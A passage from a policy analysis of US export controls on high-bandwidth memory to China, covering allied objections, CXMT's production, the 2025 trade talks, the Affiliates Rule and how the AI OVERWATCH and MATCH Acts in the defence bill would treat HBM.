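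In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a version that gives allied governments up to 240 days to adopt matching controls before the US imposes its own on their companies' equipment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The version Faisal describes gives them 150 days. Even 150 days leaves Chinese companies time to stockpile, as they did with HBM in 2024.

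### Objections to tighter controls

South Korean and Taiwanese companies would bear much of the burden of stricter rules on memory. China accounted for an estimated 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, though the worldwide shortage now makes it easier for Samsung to find other buyers. Taiwanese distributors and packaging houses would have to question customers whose orders are legal under Taiwanese law. Patel and colleagues consider Korean cooperation essential, but Seoul is less likely to cooperate if Korean companies lose Chinese sales while BIS approves Nvidia's.

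Some proposals try to limit the damage to allies. Baumgartner's text exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which should protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there. According to Faisal, negotiators also softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned outright.

Another objection is that cutting off foreign memory speeds up Chinese production. CXMT's decision to make HBM3E despite poor yields partly supports this, since Chinese designers could not get enough memory elsewhere. Huawei has also looked for ways to use less HBM. In August 2025, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly to Unveil AI Breakthrough, Potentially Cutting China’s HBM Reliance* (2025) relayed Chinese reports of a new Huawei technology for running AI models with less of it.

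But CXMT reportedly began buying HBM equipment in February 2024, ten months before the ban, and the Chinese government wants domestic chips regardless of US policy, so the ban probably sped up an existing plan. The objection is also weaker against a policy that restricts equipment as well as memory, since CXMT can't meet extra demand without the equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the administration to study the related question of whether China would reduce its own chip production if it had access to American chips.

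AI Frontiers argues that HBM controls support the policy of selling H200s to China. The Trump administration hopes that Chinese companies with access to American accelerators won't buy Huawei's, which would be more competitive if Huawei had plenty of good memory.

### HBM in the trade talks

China asked the US to relax the HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks. TrendForce, citing a Reuters summary of a *Financial Times* report, wrote that China wanted this as part of a deal before a possible summit. Patel and colleagues say the request also covered equipment for making HBM.

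BIS does not appear to have granted it. Stan wrote in November 2026 that American rules still barred Samsung and SK Hynix from selling HBM to China. The talks did affect other controls. AI Frontiers reports that BIS was considering adding CXMT to the Entity List in May 2025 and seems to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons.

They also led BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The one-year suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and it is unclear whether BIS extended it. If it did not, the rule has applied again since 10 November.

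The Affiliates Rule matters less for bare HBM than for other goods, because any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence to buy the memory. It would matter for a decoy package that qualifies as a weak processor, because a subsidiary half owned by Huawei could not receive one without a licence while the rule was in force. A smuggler could avoid the rule by selling to a broker that Huawei doesn't own.

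### Does the defence bill cover HBM?

In July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted a press report that the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. China immediately objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

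The AI OVERWATCH Act would cover HBM if its original wording survives. It applies to products "classified under Export Control Classification Number 3A090", and BIS controls HBM as 3A090.c. Read literally, the bill would put the licence requirement for HBM into law. It would also cancel existing licences for Chinese companies, forbid general licences and block new licences until the administration delivered an AI strategy to Congress. The ban on general licences could affect foreign companies that package chips in China.

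The bill mentions HBM in a provision about finished accelerators. Before approving a sale of these chips to China, BIS would have to certify that the sale would not reduce American buyers' supply of them or of parts such as HBM.

The final version may differ. Faisal's summary describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, and does not mention HBM or a bandwidth limit. The MATCH Act would affect HBM mainly by restricting CXMT. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that if the act passes, no future administration could lift those controls without Congress, even as part of a trade deal with China.
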